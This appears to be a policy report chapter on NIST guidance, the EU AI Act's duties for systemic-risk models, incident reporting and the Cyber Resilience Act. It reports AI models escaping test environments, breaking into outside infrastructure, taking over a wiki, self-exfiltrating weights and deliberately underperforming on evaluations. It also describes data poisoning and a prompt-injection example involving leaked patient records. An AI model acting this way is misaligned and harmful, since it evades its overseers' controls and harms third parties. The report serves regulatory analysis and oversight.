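Commenters had already raised the uncertainty about testing in response to the first draft of AI 800-1, which NIST published in July 2024. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) pointed out that nobody yet knew how to measure some misuse risks, and it wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. It also thought the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

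In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for the guidance to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context, such as the risks of a chatbot. It also wanted the guidance to cover systems of several AI agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next, and to include a mechanism for reporting incidents after release.

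The institute received comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the second draft, it added an appendix on test methods and two long appendices that apply the guidance to chemical and biological risks and to cyber risks. It also emphasized marginal risk more, adapted the practices for developers who publish their models' weights, and added material for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers, app stores and sites that host models for download.

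Some commenters were satisfied. The AI Alliance said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), welcomed the supply-chain guidance and the greater detail on timing. The second draft partly met SIIA's requests. It has a chapter on measurement difficulties and states that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, but it does not mark individual practices as aspirational. Developers can also adapt the practices to their own models or use other practices.

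The second draft did less to meet the Center for Data Innovation's requests. None of its practices specifically addresses systems of several agents. The institute recommends that developers report misuse in a standard format, but it did not create that format, choose a recipient or set a deadline. It may have had little choice, because it cannot use a voluntary guide to require anyone to send or receive reports. Industry asked for flexibility, but if a developer may replace any practice with one it considers equivalent, outsiders will find it hard to show that the company failed to follow the guidance.

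### Secure development under SP 800-218A

A test result applies only to the model tested. If someone later alters the weights, or if the training data contained a hidden flaw that the tests missed, the customer's model may differ from what the results describe. SP 800-218A addresses this problem.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is for three groups. "AI model producers" train models, "AI system producers" build them into software, and "AI system acquirers" buy the resulting products. For example, one company might train a language model, a second might build a note-taking tool on it, and a hospital might buy the tool.

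The document is a supplement to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for writing secure software, and readers need both. It keeps the framework's four groups of practices:

- **Prepare the organisation:** set security requirements, assign responsibilities, train staff and secure the computers used for development.
- **Protect software:** guard code, data and weights, and let recipients check that a release is genuine.
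- **Produce well-secured software:** model the threats, check the training data, review the code and test the result.
- **Respond to vulnerabilities:** find weaknesses after release, fix them and work out their causes.

Each task has a high, medium or low priority. Most tasks list what AI developers should do and what they should consider doing, but some add nothing to the general framework.

The biggest addition is a practice on checking training data before use. An attacker can "poison" the data by planting examples that teach the model a harmful behaviour, perhaps one that appears only when a user types a certain phrase. Ordinary code review won't find this, because the flaw isn't in the code. Booth and colleagues therefore say developers should look for signs of poisoning and tampering, which is a high-priority task, and track the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what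 has happened to it since. Much training data has no known origin, so developers should document which parts this applies to.

For the model weights, the guidance recommends strict limits on access, continuous monitoring, and storage separate from the training data. Developers should add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people, or computers with no connection to outside networks. They should also consider preventing all human access to the weights, so that staff could run the model but not copy the file.

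The producer should also track the provenance of the model itself, including the software libraries and training processes behind it, and supply a cryptographic hash or digital signature with each release. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. If the note-taking company downloads the weights and computes the same hash that the producer published, it knows that nobody has altered the file since. The company still depends on the producer's records to learn whether the training data were clean, although under the guidance, companies should also scan and test any model they acquire.

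Developers should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add data sources. They should also decide in advance when they would withdraw a model or return to an earlier version, since rebuilding one can take a lot of time and money.

SP 800-218A covers only cybersecurity risks, and it does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. A developer could follow every recommendation and still produce a secure model that helps users make nerve agents. AI 800-1 focuses on people who deliberately misuse a model. It discusses model theft at length but covers poisoned data much less. The two documents overlap mainly on protecting model weights.

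### The status of both documents in late 2026

SP 800-218A is meant as a starting point, "not a checklist", and remains voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires them to follow it. The hospital in the example could require the note-taking company and the model's producer to agree on who carries out each practice and how each company will attest that it has done so. EU and UK rules on what builders give their customers take a different approach. SP 800-218A is based on Version 1.1 of the underlying framework. NIST has since released Version 1.2, according to Comply Defense's *Secure Software Development Framework*, a glossary entry for government contractors.

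AI 800-1 seems to have stalled. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, and a timeline from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, shows no adoption after that. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still called it a draft. The draft cited the revoked order, a 2024 national security memorandum and an act of Congress among its foundations.

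NIST has continued the work of AI 800-1 in three narrower documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft of AI 800-2, on running and reporting automated tests, for comment until March 31, 2026. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after deployment. None of the three replaces the full sequence in AI 800-1, from forecast to disclosure.

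Newer federal documents also use different vocabulary. The Trump administration has been campaigning to rename AI "super intelligence", or SI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten practices for incidents during training and testing. It deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and gets around the limits its operator set. AI 800-1 does not cover these because it concerns models that people misuse.

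The October guidance also covers near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but did not. It tells developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems that contain them, and to red-team those systems before relying on them. Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that this guidance is also voluntary.

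NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work that include updating the agency's general instructions on cybersecurity incidents and possibly creating new resources for model developers. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, the broader guide that NIST told developers to use alongside AI 800-1.

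## EU duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act makes compulsory much of what NIST recommends. Since August 2, 2025, developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have had to test those models, manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission could not punish violations until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Developers of models that were already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

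### How a model enters the category

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, according to the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products and people that depend on it. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

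The threshold of 10^25 training operations is easier to apply. A model above it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities (Article 51), and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will (Article 52). The trillion-parameter model described earlier, trained for ten weeks on 20,000 chips, would pass 10^25 operations about 12 days into the run. Its developer would have booked the chips long before that, so the two-week period would probably start before training.

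When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. Benchmark results well below those of the leading models would be the obvious evidence. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission also publishes a list of the models in the category.

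The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, its group of independent expert advisers. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, and presumes a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. According to the European Commission, companies that fine-tune someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases.

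The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models doubted that the threshold would keep working. Their July 2025 statement appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code. They had assumed that the duties would apply to about five to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold, considering capabilities as well as compute, and giving developers a fast way to contest the presumption. If the threshold rose to the American level of 10^26, however, the Commission would have to designate leading models below it, such as some of Anthropic's, one by one.

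### The four duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures
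- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days amount to undue delay. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

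The Code is voluntary. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. A signatory can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, which protects the developer more than the Code does. Signing still has practical advantages, because the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments and the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

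OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have all four duties. Under *Article 55*, they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to influence how the Commission judges a company that rejected it.

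### The safety framework and the model report

A signatory first writes a safety framework that covers its models. The framework divides each major risk into measurable tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. For cyberattacks, one tier might begin when a model can find simple software flaws on its own, and the next when it can break into a well-defended company. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

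Every signatory must assess four risks. Three resemble the dangers listed in the 2023 US order: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model could create.

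A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines, with a safety margin, that the risks are acceptable. It chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under NIST's draft guidance, but the Code requires it to justify those criteria to a regulator that receives the framework without redactions. The signatory must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and review it at least once a year.

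In the model report, the developer applies the framework to a particular model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. The developer supplies all the test results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to bring out the model's full abilities. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards, and describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

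The Code requires developers to examine whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people have circumvented, disabled or subverted them. These requirements include both verification and validation, though the Code doesn't use those terms in this way. Testers have to match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

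For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let officials see what a score refers to, but five are too few to find rare behaviour. If a model deliberately underperformed in 1% of its test runs, five random samples would have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of including such a run, and officials would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must separately include any that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

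The developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer promptly sends an interim version. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release, so a model can be in wide use before officials finish reading it. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months. It must do so sooner if an incident, a near miss or a change in the model materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

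The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary leaves out commercially sensitive details and information that would weaken the safeguards. Article 53 has separate rules on documentation for downstream customers.

### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

The Code requires testing by qualified outside evaluators as well as by the developer. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, have expertise in the risk and experience with evaluations, and protect confidential information. The Code doesn't create a register of approved evaluators, so the developer decides who qualifies. The developer explains its choice in the model report and normally includes the evaluators' report, if one is available and confidentiality agreements allow it.

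A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also not introduce any materially different risk scenario, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it is more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship model normally would not, because it is meant to be more capable.

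The choice of reference model leaves some room for weak evidence. A developer can use any model that was on the market before the Code's publication, provided the developer knows enough about the model and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. That model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, so a developer can show that a new model is no worse than an old one even if nobody examined the old one thoroughly.

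The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the model report why the exception applied. The exception is sensible in a field with few specialists, but it also lets a company release a new flagship model without any outside evaluation.

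Signatories also have duties to outside researchers after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning, they must let the evaluators see that too. The developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

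### The security goal for model weights

To meet the cybersecurity duty, a signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences must stop. The goal must include outside criminals or other non-state groups. The Code describes such a group as having the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, up to €1 million for the operation and major existing infrastructure for attacks, but no prior access to the company. The goal covers a foreign intelligence service, which could spend much more, only if the signatory counts it among its "other expected threat actors".

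The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, spies and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of secure storage. Developers therefore need to run models in isolated environments and check the backgrounds of staff who could reach unreleased weights. They also keep a register of every stored copy, encrypt the weights and review access at least every six months. A company can replace a listed measure if its alternative achieves the same objective. These requirements resemble the protections that NIST recommends in SP 800-218A.

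The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model if a more capable one has published weights. An attacker who wants the weaker model's abilities can download the better model rather than steal the weaker one, though the exemption doesn't protect any trade secrets in the weights.

### The incident deadlines

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and suspecting a causal link "with reasonable likelihood" is enough.

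| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | In the Act's definition of a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of weights by an intruder or the model itself | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

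If an intruder steals a model's weights on June 1 and the developer discovers the theft on June 20, the developer's first report is due by June 25. If the thief used the model to shut down a power grid, with serious and irreversible effects, the developer would have two days to report after learning of its model's role. Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because officials may still be able to contain an attack while it is spreading.

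The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep the records for at least five years. The Code allows developers to depart from the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", and a developer can leave a gap in an early report if it states that it doesn't yet have the information.

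### What the definition may miss

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but that future incidents may not meet its definition of a reportable incident.

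The wording gives them good reason to worry. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's failure is a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly causes one of the harms in the table other than a cybersecurity breach. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. For example, it doesn't specify how much property damage counts as serious.

Developers also have to report only harm that has actually occurred. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and reaches the internet, but an engineer shuts it down before it enters anyone else's computers. There is no harm to report. Under the Code this is a near miss, which may require an update to the model report. The AI Office could then learn of it "within a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days.

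An escape inside the developer's own network is harder to classify. If a model copies its weights from secure storage to another company server, this is self-exfiltration under the Code's glossary, and a serious breach of that kind must be reported within five days. But under the same glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. A developer could therefore argue that the deadline applies only if the breach also caused a harm listed in Article 3(49). The AI Office could reply that signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and that waiting for damage would defeat that purpose. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* describes the criteria for reporting serious incidents as one of the questions the Code leaves open.

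A later OpenAI filing suggests that developers may report more than the definition requires. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the takeover met the definition, since nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. Hennis thought the Code may have made filing easier, because signatories agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

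This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI filed when its agents were already in the news and it had promised to disclose more. A company whose incident is not publicly known has less reason to be forthcoming. The Commission did not say when the wiki report arrived or which provision it came under. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company made it public.

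### Models inside the developer's own company

A broader dispute is whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the summer's incidents, lawyers argued that this exemption put testing outside the AI Office's authority.

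The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather reliable data. This exception would apply more naturally to a company that deliberately let an unfinished agent work on real websites than to one whose agent escaped from a simulation onto the internet, because the second company did not plan such a trial.

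The case for covering models that employees already use in their work is better. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts some purely internal uses from counting as a release, but not when the model has systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes. Under the recital, such models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal use under the Act, and tests them against the research exemptions and other objections.

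Whether the escaped model is a version of one already on sale also matters. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds on the same large initial training run as one model, before and after release. If an employee tests an updated version of a commercial model, the AI Office can therefore argue that the model is already on the market. That argument is weaker for an entirely new model, even though it may be more capable and its developer may know less about how it behaves.

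The Commission has answered these doubts only in part. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, called the Act "fully enforced" and told developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes his warning that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The warning describes the Commission's powers but doesn't explain why they would apply to a model in testing.

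*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then rely on the duty to assess and mitigate risks, which covers a model's "development", without having to show that each event was a serious incident. It would still have to overcome the research exemption. A successful case would not require developers to report future near misses, a requirement that GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends. GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

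### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers increase in severity. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists them by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| 101 | Impose fines |

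The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives the AI Office misleading information or refuses it access to a model.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 EU law amending the Act, postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent. None of the changes that 高 describes affects the four duties in Article 55.

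The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on August 24, 2026, by sending developers formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The subjects included cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said that officials had asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

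By mid-October, the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but Constantin cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

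The AI Office's ability to check the answers is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The Future Society and other groups argued in a November open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. However, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints from downstream companies and confidential reports from whistleblowers, which could reveal information that a developer left out.

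Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the companies' replies.

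## Security documentation for companies that build on a model

Most of what a developer sends the AI Office under Article 55 never reaches the companies that build products on its model. These companies have few other ways to learn how secure the model is. A firm that uses the model through an API sees only its answers. A firm that downloads the weights can run and alter them, but can't tell from them what the training data contained or whether someone planted a harmful behaviour in the model. Neither firm knows which of the developer's red-team attacks worked.

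Companies that build on a model are still responsible for their own products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on hardware and software security, a manufacturer cannot shift responsibility for its product's security onto its users or another company, as the European Commission explained in draft guidance in March 2026. If someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, and a hospital's note-taking tool follows it and leaks patient records, the tool's maker has to fix the product and answer to the regulator, even if another company trained the model.

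Customers can insist on security documents only if a law or their contract gives them that right. Voluntary standards help mainly by showing what customers could reasonably ask for.

### What the AI Act entitles customers to

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, and to keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 53*). The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers can still protect trade secrets.

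The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum documentation for companies that build on a model. Most of it is what an engineer needs to connect the model to other software, and none of it covers known attacks or safeguard tests.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* turns the list into boxes to fill in and marks who receives each answer. The form belongs to the transparency chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta and xAI did not sign. Authorities, unlike customers, have to ask for their part. Several items matter for security:

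| Item | Who receives it | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models that this one modifies | Customers and authorities | A flaw in the original may carry over |
| Software required to run the model | Customers | It may have known flaws that need patching |
| Maximum input size | Customers and the AI Office | It limits how much hostile text fits in one request |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling | Customers and authorities | Attackers can plant text on public websites |
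| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash | Authorities | It exposes tampering with a downloaded file |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable data sources | Authorities | They indicate how carefully the developer screened the data |
| Known attacks, filters and safeguard test results | Nobody | The form has no box for them |

Leaving out the hash is odd, since the customer is the one who downloads the file and needs to check it. A developer can still publish the hash, as NIST recommends in SP 800-218A. The data entries also lack detail. A customer can't tell from a ticked box for "web crawling" which sites the developer used.

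AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers that signed it to provide additional information within 14 days of a customer's request, except in exceptional circumstances. The customer must need the information both to understand the capabilities and limitations that matter for its product and to comply with the AI Act. A safeguard that fails on long documents is arguably such a limitation, so a customer has a case for requesting information about it.

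A customer has a weaker case for requesting information that it needs to comply with a different law. Recital 101 of the AI Act says that customers need to understand models to fulfil their obligations "under this or other regulations", but Article 53, which takes precedence, mentions only the AI Act. A developer could therefore refuse a request made purely to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

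Article 53(2) exempts developers of many open-source models from the duty to document them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and release the model under a free licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute it. Publishing the weights under a licence that restricts their use is not enough. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so customers get documentation for the most capable open models but may get none for smaller ones.

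### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is also law, but it places its duties on the manufacturer of the finished product. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, the Act covers software that users install or otherwise run on their own systems, but generally not software they access remotely. An app that a hospital installs is therefore a product under the Act, but a model that the app reaches through an API usually isn't a separate product.

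The Act is less clear about downloadable weights. It defines software as computer code, and a developer could argue that a file of numbers is not code. Developers who give software away usually don't count as manufacturers under the Act, but Orrick notes that they can if they use the free software to make money from other products or services. A company that ships the weights inside its own app has to secure them as part of that app, whether or not their developer counts as a manufacturer.

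**Checks on components.** From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free ones, do not compromise the product's security. They work out what they need from each component and check that the component provides it. In its draft guidance, the Commission suggested using the supplier's security documentation as evidence and running tests where appropriate. It also wanted manufacturers to treat another company's online service much like a component. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, describes the same approach in the final guidance of July 2026, which is not legally binding.

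The customer has a duty to check but no right to the supplier's documents. If a model's developer won't disclose how it tested for hidden instructions, the customer can run its own tests, limit what the model can do, or choose another model. It might, for example, require a doctor's approval before the tool sends anything outside the hospital. It may not simply accept the risk, because the Act doesn't take the manufacturer's own risk tolerance into account. This is stricter than NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

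Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting the products' security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. Manufacturers make one submission to both a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

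The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its own product. SCHUTZWERK lists three things to establish for a flawed component: that the product contains the vulnerable code, that an attacker can reach that code in the product, and that someone is exploiting it there. Under this test, a researcher's demonstration of a new jailbreak would not require every company that uses the model to report it.

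The definition of a severe incident is broader in one respect than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. According to the text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it includes events that are "capable of" damaging a product's ability to protect important data or functions, even if they haven't yet done so. Manufacturers can also report near misses voluntarily. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, including those whose support period has ended.

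Most other duties start in December 2027, on the same day as the component checks. Manufacturers will need a written risk assessment, technical documentation and the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. They will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless they expect people to use the product for less time. This could be difficult for a company that uses a model through an API, since the developer may change or retire the model long before that period ends. The law firm CMS points out that a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight.

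Products must also come without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", in the wording of Annex I on cyberresilienceact.eu. This requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the Commission accepts that some risk will remain after appropriate measures. A manufacturer would probably have to show that a misled model can't do much damage in its product, rather than that nobody can mislead it. Few products that use a language model would qualify if every known way to mislead the model counted as a vulnerability.

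### Software and AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program, usually in a format that other software can read. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain the library. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their documentation. Market authorities can request it, but manufacturers do not have to give it to their customers.

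An ordinary SBOM would list the software that runs a model but might omit what shaped the model's behaviour. In seminar slides, Garberding (2026) adds training data, weights, fine-tuning and prompts to the usual list of dependencies. CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials and the AI and dataset profiles of SPDX 3.0 can already record such information. The Act requires only the software list, but CMS presumes that manufacturers will in practice also need an AI bill of materials.

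These lists are most useful for tracing a known problem. If researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset, a company with a complete AI bill of materials can look up which of its models used that dataset, but it still has to test whether the examples affected those models. The list is only as complete as the developer's disclosures, and under the EU form a customer may learn nothing more specific than "publicly available datasets".

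### The UK code, the ETSI standard and US contracts

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, addresses the needs of a customer's security team more directly. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles. It uses "shall" for what a company must do to comply and "should" for recommendations.

Under the code, developers shall release hashes for the model components they share and notify the companies that run their systems of security updates and of threats the developers cannot resolve. They should also share their test findings and document the model's guardrails and potential failure modes. Annex XII omits most of these provisions.

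ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ETSI did not write EN 304 223 as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a developer that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act. A customer can still require the standard in a contract, which is easier than drafting its own list of security requirements.

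US federal agencies rely on contracts to get security documentation. In a December 2025 memo, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies that buy large language models to obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memo implements an order against ideological bias in AI, so these documents needn't include much about attacks. In January 2026, the same office withdrew a government-wide requirement for software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and its contracts can include a right to request a software bill of materials (SBOM).

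Private customers can ask for similar or better terms, such as notice of exploited flaws within a day and several months' notice before a model version is withdrawn. A hospital group with a large budget may get them, but a start-up that pays by credit card will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

### Two makers of hospital software

Suppose that in early 2028, when all these duties apply, two companies sell note-taking apps that European hospitals install on their own computers. Neither app helps with diagnosis or treatment, because doing so could make it a medical device and take it out of the Cyber Resilience Act. One, the API company, sends each recording to a model on the model developer's servers. The other, the open-weights company, ships a small open-source model with its app. That model has no systemic risk, so its developer is exempt from the documentation duty.

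| What the company wants | API company | Open-weights company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XII documentation | Can demand it | Cannot demand it | Law |
| Additional information within 14 days | Can demand it if the developer signed the transparency chapter | Cannot demand it | Voluntary code |
| A hash of the model file | Has no file to check | Can use one if the developer publishes it | Standard |
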